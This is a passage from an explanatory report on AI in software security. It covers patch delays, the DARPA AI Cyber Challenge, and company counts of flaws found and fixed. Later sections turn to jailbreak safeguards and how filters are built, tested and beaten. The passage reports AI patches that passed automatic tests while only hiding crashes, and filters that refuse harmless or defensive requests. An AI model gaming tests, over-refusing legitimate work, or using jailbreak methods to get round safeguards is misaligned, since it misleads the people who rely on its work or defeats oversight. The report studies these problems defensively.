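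The researcher then waits for the volunteers to triage the report, which means working out whether the flaw is real, how dangerous it is and whether someone has already reported it. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, estimates that this takes hours to days per report. He leads development of curl, a data-transfer tool with many billions of installations. The first wave of AI-written reports described functions and crashes that did not exist, and in February he stopped paying rewards for finding flaws. Newer reports are mostly accurate, but good reports take longer to assess. Many describe ordinary bugs that don't affect security, and people who run the same AI tools report the same flaws.

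Once Stenberg has confirmed a flaw, the fix is usually quick to write, although the reports rarely include one. *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives two weeks as the average time to patch a serious flaw found by the company's AI. Much of that time probably goes on checking, discussion and waiting for a volunteer to be free.

The fix then needs testing to confirm that it removes the flaw and that old photographs still open. One volunteer may have to wait for the other, since many projects require a second person to approve each change.

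Even a finished fix may not reach the version that people use, because projects often support older versions and someone has to copy the fix into each. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses a search for fixes that exist in a project's main code but not in a released version. These gaps used to be very hard to find and are now very easy to find, which helps attackers as well as defenders.

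The app's developer and the maker of the X-ray machine wait for the volunteers to release the library, then test and release their own products. Some suppliers are trying to shorten this wait. Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026) reports that Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu version of Linux, has moved to a two-week update cycle. On a fixed two-week schedule, a fix finished at a random time still waits a week on average. Madhavapeddy, the OCaml maintainer, also argues for faster releases, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026).

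The hospital is last in line, and after installing the new software it still has to check that the flaw is gone. In *AI Could Find Flaws Faster Than IT Can Patch in 2027*, Lojo (2026) advises IT teams to verify each fix before closing the ticket.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, ran a contest to find out how much of this work AI systems could do alone. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analysed the August 2025 final using the contest's database and the finalists' code. Seven teams' systems ran for about 143 hours without human help. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on AI models.

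The scored challenges contained 63 planted flaws in real open-source projects. The organizers wrote most of the flaws, modelling them on older flaws so that the AI models could not simply remember the answers. The systems had to search a whole project for 33 of the flaws. For the other 30, they received a recent change to the code and had to find what was wrong with it, which is much easier. To prove a flaw, a system had to supply an input that triggered it, for example one that crashed the program. Patches earned more points than proofs, and early submissions earned more than late ones.

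All 54 flaws that Schneier on Security counted in this contest were planted. The teams patched 43 of them, according to *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*, an announcement by ARPA-H, the health research agency that helped run the contest. DARPA describes this as 68% of the flaws identified, but 43 is 68% of all 63 planted flaws and 80% of the 54 that the teams found. In the semifinal a year earlier, teams found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%.

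DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* reports an average of 45 minutes to patch a flaw, total spending of $359,000, and a cost of $152 per successful task. A task could be a proof, a patch, a verdict on someone else's report, or a bundle of these. Dividing the total by the 43 patched flaws gives about $8,300 each, but that includes spending by seven teams working on the same flaws. The cost for a single system to find and fix a flaw is therefore between $152 and $8,300, since doing both takes more than one task.

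The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. ARPA-H counted 18 such flaws and 11 patches, while Zhang and colleagues counted 25 flaws and 12 patches. In a follow-up that ended in March 2026, the finalists found 83 flaws in important open-source software, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

A patch can pass every automatic test and still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues gave the contest's planted flaws to two AI agents, Claude Code and a simpler one, and had experts read the patches that passed. The experts rejected 20 of Claude Code's 53 patches (38%) and 26 of the other agent's 57 (46%). Some rejected patches hid a crash without removing its cause, for instance by stopping an endless loop after a fixed number of rounds. One made an image library produce the wrong colours at the edges of pictures. The contest's two top-scoring systems did better, with 16% and 21% of their patches wrong.

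Claude Code's patches cost about $120 in model use, and checking them took a week of expert time. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes than those from 2025. But as long as someone has to read each patch, much of the work will remain even if AI writes the patches.

Building software also held up the automated systems. The code for Wireshark, a program that analyses network traffic, took up about a terabyte of disk space once built, which may have stopped two of the leading systems. Building it also used most of the 30 minutes that the winning system allowed for one flaw, leaving too little time for a patch that one of its agents could write.

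### What the AI companies have found and fixed

Google has separate systems for finding and fixing flaws. Techzine's *Google's AI Big Sleep discovers twenty new security vulnerabilities in open source* describes an early batch of flaws found by Big Sleep. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that CodeMender, which writes patches, had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months.

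In July 2026, Kilian and Ingram announced in *From Finding to Fixing* that Google would attach CodeMender's patches to bug reports from OSS-Fuzz. OSS-Fuzz is a free service that tests open-source programs with huge numbers of automatically generated inputs, and it has found tens of thousands of bugs. For now, the patches cover only memory errors in C and C++ programs, and Google engineers review each patch before sending it. They send none to projects that restrict AI-written code.

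Anthropic's results show how quickly AI has improved at finding software flaws. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks, 14 of them high-severity. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, then tested a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version. By May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had used that model to find more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software.

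Far fewer fixes have followed in open-source software. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its models have found there, which stood as follows on November 2:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, including 3,225 without outside review | 5,087 |
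| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |
| Patch installed by users | Not counted |

Maintainers had patched 12% of the flaws reported to them. Some reports were recent, and Anthropic normally gives maintainers 90 days before it publishes a flaw. Anthropic says human triage limits how fast flaws can be disclosed. At their pace so far, about 6,400 findings a year, the firms would need more than four years to review the roughly 28,000 that nobody has reviewed or sent directly to maintainers. Sending everything at once would only shift the backlog to maintainers, some of whom have already asked Anthropic to slow down.

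Other people can find the same flaws while the reports wait. The security company VulnCheck identified 18 flaws that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them. An attacker could find such flaws too.

Some of the 629 patches may not yet have reached users in a release. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) counts a flaw as patched once the fix has "landed", which in open-source projects can mean that it has been merged into the main code but not yet released. According to the same page, some totals fell between October and November because Anthropic had found many duplicates among its own reports.

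Companies that own their code can patch flaws faster. In the first three weeks of a tool called Claude Security, Anthropic's model helped to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to businesses fixing their own code instead of waiting for volunteers.

OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reports much larger numbers for a similar tool, Codex Security. Between March and June, human reviewers marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed, and an automatic check classed more than 500,000 as fixed. These numbers are hard to compare with Anthropic's 629, since a finding in a customer's own code may be minor. The 500,000 figure also depends on the automatic check, and in the DARPA contest many wrong patches passed automatic tests.

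OpenAI and the security company Trail of Bits have also started Patch the Planet, in which experts bring maintainers finished patches. In the first week, the work covered 19 open-source projects and maintainers accepted 37 changes, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). Some of these changes added tests or tools, so they fixed fewer than 37 flaws.

None of these figures measure how many people installed the fixes. A fix to a software library inside millions of devices may protect almost nobody for months, whereas a fix to a company's own website may protect every visitor as soon as the company deploys it.

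### Speeding up a 50-day cycle

A hypothetical patch cycle shows how much the slow steps matter. Defenders take 5 days to find and triage a flaw, 5 to write the fix, 10 to test and release it, and 30 to install it.

| Change | Find and triage | Write | Test and release | Install | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 50 days |
| First two steps instant | 0 | 0 | 10 | 30 | 40 days |
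| Everything except installation ten times faster | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 30 | 32 days |
| Only installation twice as fast | 5 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 35 days |
| Both of the last two changes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 15 | 17 days |

Instant discovery, triage and writing would save only 20% of the time. Making everything except installation ten times faster would save 36%, barely more than the 30% from installing twice as fast. Computer scientists call the general rule Amdahl's law. If a cycle lasts T days and a fraction f of it becomes s times faster, then

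new length = (1 − f)T + fT/s

Here T is 50 days, f is 0.4 and s is 10, so the new length is 30 + 2 = 32 days. The cycle never takes less than 30 days, however large s becomes.

The protection gained by saving 18 days depends on when attackers learn of the flaw. If they find it on the same day as the defenders, the last machines to get the patch are open to attack for 32 days instead of 50. But if attackers learn of it from the patch, those machines are exposed for 30 days whether or not those 18 days are saved.

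The table leaves out another benefit of faster discovery, because the 50 days start only when defenders begin looking. If AI helped defenders find one of the long-lived secret flaws in RAND's study two years sooner, that would matter far more than saving 18 days afterwards.

The table also covers only one flaw, but flaws compete for the same people's time. Suppose a project's maintainers can deal with five reports a week, and AI raises the number arriving from four to eight. The backlog grows by three a week. After 20 weeks, 60 reports are waiting, and a new one waits 12 weeks before anyone starts on it. AI has made discovery faster but the time from report to fix much longer. Maintainers could deal with the most dangerous flaws first, but they have to triage the reports to identify them.

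*Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of software flaws published in 2026 passed 100,000 on November 13, more than double the total for 2025. It also reports a hopeful sign from Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, who thinks the flood of AI-prompted patches may have peaked.

### Why installation takes so long

Part of the delay is caution about faulty updates. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty 2024 update after little more than an hour, but it had already crashed computers, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. A hospital that waits a few days before installing an update can let others discover such problems first.

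Caution becomes more reasonable as releases contain more fixes. In July 2026, according to Hendrix and Faler, Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in one monthly release. Suppose each fix has a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking something important at a particular hospital. A release with 60 fixes would then cause trouble about 0.6% of the time, and one with 622 about 6% of the time. The hospital therefore has more reason to test the larger release before installing it, even though the larger release is also more urgent to install.

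In November 2026, a series of outages made people ask whether hurried patching was already breaking things. US officials blamed maintenance and technical changes and ruled out a coordinated attack, according to ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026). The known details only partly support blaming security patches. The Federal Aviation Administration halted flights across the country after workers replaced copper cables with fibre and the extra data overwhelmed an older system. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, and Apple blamed an internal update. Vasant Dhar, a professor of data science at New York University, told ABC News that nobody had fully explained the outages.

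Owners of some equipment have little choice about when to update its software. A hospital usually can't change an X-ray machine's software itself. The manufacturer first has to make sure that the machine still gives the right dose after the update, and may have to document this for regulators. A power station may be able to restart its control computers only during planned maintenance, once or twice a year.

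Other equipment never gets a fix, because its maker has closed or no longer supports it. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. The flaw would have let an attacker forge the certificate that proves a website belongs to a bank. The library's developers have fixed it, but each device stays vulnerable until its manufacturer includes the fix in an update and the owner installs it.

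Shortages of open-source developers add to the delay. OpenAI cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard which found that in 94% of the widely used open-source projects studied, fewer than ten developers wrote more than 90% of the code added in a year. A hospital with technicians ready to install a fix may still have to wait for a few overworked volunteers to release it.

Money can speed up some of the work. Hendrix and Faler report that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found. AI agents could also do some of it by listing the machines that need an update, trying the update on copies, and undoing it if something breaks. The 30 days in the example could therefore be shortened. But an agent can't make it safe to restart an X-ray machine while a patient is on it, and somebody still has to accept the risk of an outage.

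### Protection that does not wait for a patch

With automatic updates, the owner doesn't have to do anything. Firefox is close to the ideal case, because Mozilla writes the browser, fixes its flaws and can deliver the new version straight to users. Finding and fixing flaws faster can therefore protect users quickly.

The CrowdStrike update was automatic too. Companies can limit the damage from a faulty update by sending it to a small share of machines first. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% and stopped when those machines crashed, about 85,000 computers would have failed instead of 8.5 million. But the other 99% have to wait for the fix. Attackers can also take over the system that delivers updates. In 2020, about 18,000 customers of the software company SolarWinds installed an update to which Russian spies had added a backdoor.

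If an X-ray machine can't take updates, the hospital can make it safer by putting it on a separate network and letting it communicate only with the computer that stores the images. Like general resistance in hosts, this isolation can work against attacks that nobody has seen before. But doctors still need the images, so some connection has to remain, and a technician's infected laptop could bypass the barrier. Isolation also becomes harder to maintain as people add exceptions for remote repairs or new software.

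Anthropic recommends several other measures that don't depend on a patch arriving in time, including safer default settings and requiring a second proof of identity at login. This second proof can stop an attacker who has stolen a password, but not one who uses a flaw to skip the login page. Anthropic also recommends detailed logs, which don't prevent a break-in but help defenders notice it and limit the harm.

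Another approach is to make whole classes of flaw impossible. Memory-safe languages, such as Rust and Java, prevent a program from reading or writing outside the memory it has set aside. If the photograph program had been written in such a language, the false number in the file might have crashed it, but the extra data could not have spilled into neighbouring memory. Using these languages would prevent many real flaws. About two thirds of the 95 catalogue entries Anthropic lists from its open-source programme involve accessing memory outside the permitted area or using memory after the program has released it.

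The remaining third includes flaws that a language that checks memory would not catch. One is the certificate flaw in wolfSSL. Another, in the chat program Rocket.Chat, let an attacker bypass the login and gain an administrator's powers. In the DARPA contest, 12 of the 18 real flaws in ARPA-H's count were in programs written in Java, which already checks memory.

Old code is a problem too, because somebody has to rewrite it. AI can help, and Google DeepMind uses CodeMender both to rewrite existing code and to patch individual flaws. But rewriting can introduce new mistakes, and users still have to install the result. The benefits come sooner when developers use a safe language for new code.

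Checking code before release avoids the patch cycle for the flaws it catches. Codex Security, for example, can examine each change before it goes into use. In the earlier example, a company fixed a tenth of its program's flaws each month and added five more, and the number settled at 50. If checks caught four of every five new flaws, only one would get through each month, and the number would eventually settle at 10. The old flaws would take time to clear, so the program would still have about 21 flaws in total after a year.

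A check can also find only the flaws that the model running it can recognize. Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox, and shortly afterwards Mythos Preview led Mozilla to 271 more. Code that passes today's best check may therefore still contain flaws that an attacker can find with next year's model.

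## Can safeguards on AI models keep pace with attempts to misuse them?

The AI models that helped Mozilla find hundreds of flaws in Firefox could also help criminals find flaws. Companies that offer such models therefore add safeguards, which some users try to get past with techniques called jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a field, such as biological weapons, rather than on a single question.

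Companies that host their own models have an advantage over the hospital with the X-ray machine. The models run on computers the company controls, so a new filter covers every conversation as soon as the company switches it on, and users don't have to install anything. But the company still has to learn of a jailbreak, then build and test a fix, and the jailbreak keeps working in the meantime.

### How a provider protects a hosted model

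Refusal training changes the model itself, using harmful requests paired with refusals and ordinary requests paired with useful answers. To change the model's behaviour later, the developer has to retrain it and check that it hasn't become worse at something else, so refusal training is usually the slowest safeguard to update.

Classifiers are separate, smaller AI systems that score each request and reply, and block the conversation if the score is too high. The developer can retrain a classifier without changing the main model. Anthropic introduced its version in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) and trained it on artificial examples generated from a written list of what is and isn't allowed. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an open classifier whose training examples are labeled by the part of the policy they cover, so when the classifier misses something, its developers can see which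 part needs more examples.

Account monitoring looks for patterns across many conversations, so it can catch a customer whose individual requests look innocent. The provider can then close the account. But monitoring often detects misuse only after the model has answered. According to *Exstill* (2026), OpenAI sometimes runs its most careful check alongside a conversation so that users don't have to wait. Monitoring also requires records, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company keeps Fable 5 customer data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks.

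### From one example to a new filter

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) asked how much a provider could do after seeing a jailbreak only once. People had publicly broken many new defences within hours of release, so repairing defences quickly looked more promising than trying again to build a perfect filter.

Rapid response begins when the provider finds one successful jailbreak in its records or learns about one from a report. A language model summarizes how the jailbreak works and writes imitations of it with other harmful aims. The provider trains a classifier on the imitations and on harmless requests from real users, then adjusts the classifier's threshold to keep the overall refusal rate about the same.

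Peng and colleagues tested this with six kinds of jailbreak on three models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. The best classifier was trained on one example of each kind and on imitations of those examples. It reduced the success rate of new attempts of the same kinds by a factor of more than 240, and that of altered versions it had not seen by a factor of more than 15.

If a jailbreak originally worked half the time, these reductions would leave success rates of about 0.2% for the familiar version and 3.3% for an altered one. If each try were independent, an attacker would have even odds of getting through within about 330 tries with the familiar version, but within only 21 with the altered one. The filter therefore works much better alongside account monitoring, which can stop a customer after 20 failed tries.

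Much of the protection came from the imitations. Attempts succeeded 12% of the time on average when the classifier trained on the original examples alone, and 1.3% when it also had 1,000 imitations of each. B cells do something a little similar during an infection, when they mutate around a receptor that already binds weakly. In both cases, the defender creates variation close to something that works instead of waiting for the opponent's next move.

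But Peng and colleagues chose the altered versions in advance, whereas real attackers can study a new filter and adapt to it. The researchers warn that people who know how the response works may learn to exploit it. Rapid response also depends on the provider recognizing a harmful answer after sending it. That delay may be acceptable when an attacker needs weeks of help, but not when a single answer is enough to do the damage.

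### An update in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with filters meant to block help with hacking. Amazon researchers found a way to make the model identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. On June 12, the US government barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities, so it switched the model off for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new classifier blocks the researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases. The government lifted its restrictions on June 30, and Anthropic switched the model back on the next day.

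Those 18 days are a poor measure of how long a filter takes to build, because Anthropic was also discussing the report with the government. People disagree about how urgent the problem was. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says the government acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak. Anthropic said on June 12 that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It later found that much weaker models, including its own Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but if it is right, the jailbreak gave attackers very little they could not get elsewhere.

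Providers can also be slow to learn of a jailbreak. Among the leading developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a definite way to report one, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent the company then called xAI evidence of a universal jailbreak, including screenshots of very dangerous answers, and received only an automated reply.

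Google has said that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, and it excludes jailbreaks from its vulnerability reporting programme. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because developers can already block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both could be right, since retraining a filter may be quick while changing the main model's behaviour takes much longer.

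Triaging jailbreaks also takes time, as it did with AI-written reports of software flaws. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for jailbreak severity. It would account for how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it.

### Cheaper filters

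The first version of Anthropic's classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 artificial jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, according to *Exstill*. But it increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduced this cost by checking conversations in two stages. A cheap first check covers everything and passes only suspicious conversations to a larger classifier, which reads each reply together with the request that led to it. The cheap check is a probe, a simple formula that uses numbers the main model has already computed while writing its answer. If x is the list of those numbers at some point in the answer, the probe's score is

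z = w · x + b

Training sets the weights w and the constant b. The system averages scores over neighbouring words, so that one odd word doesn't block a whole answer. For suspicious conversations, it combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Combining the probe and the classifier works better than using either alone, probably because they tend to make different mistakes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) discusses similar arrangements, in which a more compute-intensive check runs only on cases that a lighter check leaves in doubt.

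Cunningham and colleagues had people try to break four versions of the system. They counted a jailbreak as serious if it got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computing cost relative to the first system | Serious jailbreaks found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and replies | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
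| One classifier for the whole conversation | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 28% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The first system added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The last one adds less than 1%, so a provider can afford to run such a filter on every conversation.

There is weaker evidence that the last system is also the hardest to break. If it were as easy to break as the first, testers would be expected to find about four serious jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts, but would still find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The three newer systems together had eight serious jailbreaks in 993,000 attempts, less than half the first system's rate, which is better evidence of progress.

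Cunningham and colleagues also compare the last system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported for the original classifiers in 2025. Their own version of the older design already had a rate of 0.073%, so most of the improvement came before the newer designs.

Testers found no universal jailbreak for the last system in an estimated 1,736 hours of work. Experts outside the official test did find universal jailbreaks for the version with both a small and a larger classifier, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

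### How long a jailbreak takes to find

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, measures safeguards by how long its experts need to defeat them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart. The experts needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one model and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, in the other.

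Part of the difference is that a publicly known jailbreak still worked on the first model, but the experts had to invent a new one for the second. Someone exploiting a published software flaw has a similar head start over someone looking for a zero-day. Blocking known jailbreaks therefore helps considerably, even if unknown ones still work.

Progress has been uneven. Davies, who leads the institute's team of simulated attackers, reports in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that bypassing safeguards took about five hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content. In May 2026, The New York Times reported that Davies's team had needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot (*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, 2026). This suggests that protection has improved outside biology too, although the models and requests were different.

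UK AISI concludes that how well a model resists attacks depends mostly on how much effort its developers put into defences. In data from a public competition, differences in capability explained less than 10% of the variation in resistance between models. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested for its report. In February 2026, it announced an automated method that worked against the best-defended systems.

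Seven hours is still much less than the 18 days that Fable 5 was offline. Suppose attackers take an average of a days to find a new jailbreak, the provider takes d days to notice and block it, and the attackers then start again. They have a working jailbreak for this share of the time:

d / (a + d)

| Average time to find a jailbreak | Blocked after 18 days | Blocked after 1 day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 95% | 50% |
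| 40 days | 31% | 2% |

Even when jailbreaks are 40 times harder to find, attackers have a working one almost a third of the time if the provider takes 18 days to respond. If the provider responds within a day, that share drops to 2%. The table's estimates favor defenders because they leave out the possibility that attackers save a second jailbreak for later, as they can with zero-days.

Attackers can also choose the provider with the weakest safeguards, so one well-protected model doesn't prevent misuse if another offers the same help. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, the testing organization Gleave leads, estimated that the cost of a universal jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold across four leading models. It found no universal jailbreak costing less than an estimated $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were much cheaper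 to break.

### Harmless requests blocked and harmful ones missed

Lowering a filter's threshold to catch more misuse also blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic deliberately sets low thresholds for Fable 5's filters, so they block many requests that are probably harmless. The new classifier from June 2026 flags even more such requests during ordinary programming.

Serious misuse is rare, so even an accurate filter mostly blocks harmless requests. Suppose a provider receives 100 million requests a day, and 100 of them are seriously harmful. A filter that blocks 95 of those and 0.05% of the rest will block about 50,000 harmless requests. Only about one blocked request in 530 is harmful, so the provider can't reasonably close an account after a single block. At a false alarm rate of 0.38%, the filter would block about 380,000 harmless requests a day.

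Some of those requests come from defenders. A programmer who asks a model to check a photo app for flaws may use almost the same words as someone who plans to attack it. A filter that refuses both slows the repair as well as the attack. Anthropic reduces this problem by sending requests blocked by Fable 5's filters to an older model, Opus 4.8. It also gives selected security organizations Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards.

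*BioFirewall* (2026) measured how often Claude models refused to screen biological sequences for hazards. Sonnet 5 refused 83% of the toxins and 38% of the harmless sequences. Opus 4.8 refused 76% of the toxins but only 7% of the harmless sequences, so a model can refuse far fewer harmless requests without becoming much more permissive. But the screening was itself a safety check, so refusing to examine toxins also hindered legitimate work.

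Missed misuse is harder to count than unnecessary refusals, because users complain when they are wrongly refused, while criminals with a working jailbreak have every reason to keep quiet. Tests with hired attackers show how hard a filter is to beat, but not how often people beat it in secret. Rapid response can't begin until somebody notices a successful jailbreak, and the attacker keeps any answers obtained before it is blocked.

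### Training an attacker and a defender together

A provider that learns only from its users' jailbreaks will always be responding to attacks that have already worked. To get ahead, developers can train two models against each other before release. An attacking model writes requests and earns a reward when the defending model gives a harmful answer. The defender then trains on the requests that succeeded, the attacker trains against the improved defender, and the process repeats, so the two models coevolve without real victims.

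Peng and colleagues note that developers usually do this sort of adversarial training before release, while rapid response deals with jailbreaks that appear afterwards. They suggest that stronger automated attacks could improve rapid response too, particularly against unfamiliar versions of a jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues likewise recommend using automated attacks to improve their classifiers' training data.

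In joint training, an attacker rewarded only for success may repeat one trick that works and stop producing others, much as the fast-breeding parasites lost type b. The defender then gets no practice against other attacks. Developers can avoid this by rewarding the attacker for variety as well as success.

A defending model trained only on the latest attacks can also lose its resistance to older ones, as the hepatitis C patient's antibodies did. Keeping old attacks in the training data makes lasting improvement more likely. Developers can check whether improvement lasts by running a time-shift experiment on copies of the attacking and defending models saved after each round.

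A defender could also win every round by refusing everything, so training must reward it for answering harmless requests. Even then, it might do well against the attacker it trained against but badly against people, who can think of attacks that never came up in training. The best test is against people whose methods played no part in the training. Cunningham and colleagues tested their probe on about 7,000 exchanges written by such people.

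### Models that the developer cannot update

The developer of an open-weight model can't change the copies that people have already downloaded. The developer may release a safer version later, but someone who wants to misuse the old one has no reason to switch. UK AISI notes that users can cheaply remove the refusal training and turn off any filters. They can also experiment in private, so the developer doesn't see attempts that the provider of a hosted model might have noticed.

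Some open-weight models have little resistance to misuse from the start. British and American government testers found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, helped develop exploits and carry out offensive hacking operations without refusing, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

Moonshot tried to limit the hacking ability of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, before releasing the weights. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company had noticed this ability growing as it trained the model further. It traced the growth to security material in the general training data and security exercises in a later stage of training, where the model learns by attempting tasks. Moonshot removed both but kept the ordinary programming tasks.

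The company then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. For each flaw, the model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to write an exploit that would let it run its own code. The released version succeeded on 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the removals.

The failure rate therefore doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model is still very capable. The earlier K3 scored 33.3%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The removals prevented only about a sixth of the 57-percentage-point rise that would have occurred without them. Hacking is probably difficult to separate from programming, since someone who understands a program well enough to repair it often understands how to break it. Removing dangerous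 material may work better in fields that have less in common with everyday tasks.

Moonshot said it aimed to avoid raising the highest level of hacking ability available in an open-weight model, a more modest goal than making the model harmless. On Moonshot's own test, a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7%, and the removals lowered K3.1 Pro's score from above that level to below it. Moonshot also argues that open models help defenders, for instance by checking old code that rarely gets a security review.

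Moonshot can't improve its removal of security material after the model's release, as it could a filter on a hosted model. Anyone with enough computing power can also train a downloaded copy on similar material.

Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months, so good safeguards on closed models can delay the spread of a dangerous ability. UK AISI calls this delay an "adaptation buffer". It protects people only if defenders use the time to find flaws and get fixes installed.

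## If both sides automate, which one gains?

If AI makes both sides ten times faster, attackers have an exploit 3.2 days after a patch instead of 32, and defenders patch half of their remaining machines every 4.3 days instead of every 43. When the exploit arrives, 60% of machines are still exposed, as before, because that share depends only on the ratio of the two times. Control in the game FlipIt also depends only on the ratio of the players' rates.

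Each flaw would do less harm, since the average machine would be exposed for about 6 days instead of 62. But if AI also finds flaws ten times as fast, there would be ten times as many, each open for a tenth as long, so the average number open at any moment would stay the same.

In practice, automation is uneven. Some steps stay slow, one side may get the best models earlier, and the supply of flaws may eventually run low. Each of these can give one side an advantage it would not have if both sides simply sped up equally.

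### Which steps speed up

Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?*, used simple mathematical models to study how better technology would change three parts of the contest. Their model of the race between patches and exploits uses historical delays. About 80% of flaws had a patch by the time they became public, and about half had an exploit within 50 days. After 100 days, only about half of all machines had patches for half of all flaws. Lohn and Jackson then varied these delays and calculated how many computers would be exposed on day 100.

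| Change | Computers exposed on day 100, compared with no change |
|---|---|
| Patches written instantly | About 20% fewer |
| Exploits written instantly | 60% more |
| Both written instantly | 30% more |
| Patches installed five times as fast | About a fifth as many |

Lohn and Jackson describe the last change as a 400% decrease. Exposure can't fall by more than 100%, so they presumably mean that it would be 400% higher without the change.

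The most important case is the third row, where programmers on both sides become equally fast but attackers gain because owners still install patches at the old speed.

Phishing, in which an attacker sends deceptive emails, has no such delay. In Lohn and Jackson's model, the attacker sends N emails to one organization and succeeds if somebody clicks and nobody raises the alarm:

chance of success = [1 − (1 − c)^N] × [(1 − m)(1 − h)]^N

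Here c is the chance that an employee clicks on an email, m the chance that a filter flags it, and h the chance that a person reports it. Sending more emails makes both a click and an alarm more likely. With ordinary emails and a 3% click rate, the attacker does best with 26 emails and succeeds 28% of the time. If AI writes emails convincing enough for a 30% click rate, nine emails succeed 84% of the time. (The formula gives 84% if people report 0.5% of the emails. With the 1.5% that Lohn and Jackson list, the best result is 77%.) If filters also improve, from flagging 1% of emails to 25%, the success rate drops back to 28%.

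Better filters can cancel out better emails because a filter protects everyone in the organization as soon as it is running. But the model doesn't show that the two improvements are equally easy to make.

For the search for flaws, Lohn and Jackson use a power law:

flaws found per day = a t^(−k)

The constant a sets the initial rate, t is the time spent searching, and k sets how quickly discoveries slow down. For fuzzing, which tests a program with many generated inputs, Lohn and Jackson take k to be 3. Counting from day 1, a fuzzer would then find 99% of its eventual total by day 10, so a faster fuzzer mostly finds the same flaws sooner. For a crowd of human researchers, k is about 0.4. Ten times as much searching eventually finds about four times as many flaws, and the model puts no limit on the total. Lohn and Jackson therefore welcomed tools that search faster but worried about tools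 that keep finding new flaws as people do, since these could give attackers more flaws to exploit and defenders more to fix.

### How those expectations have held up

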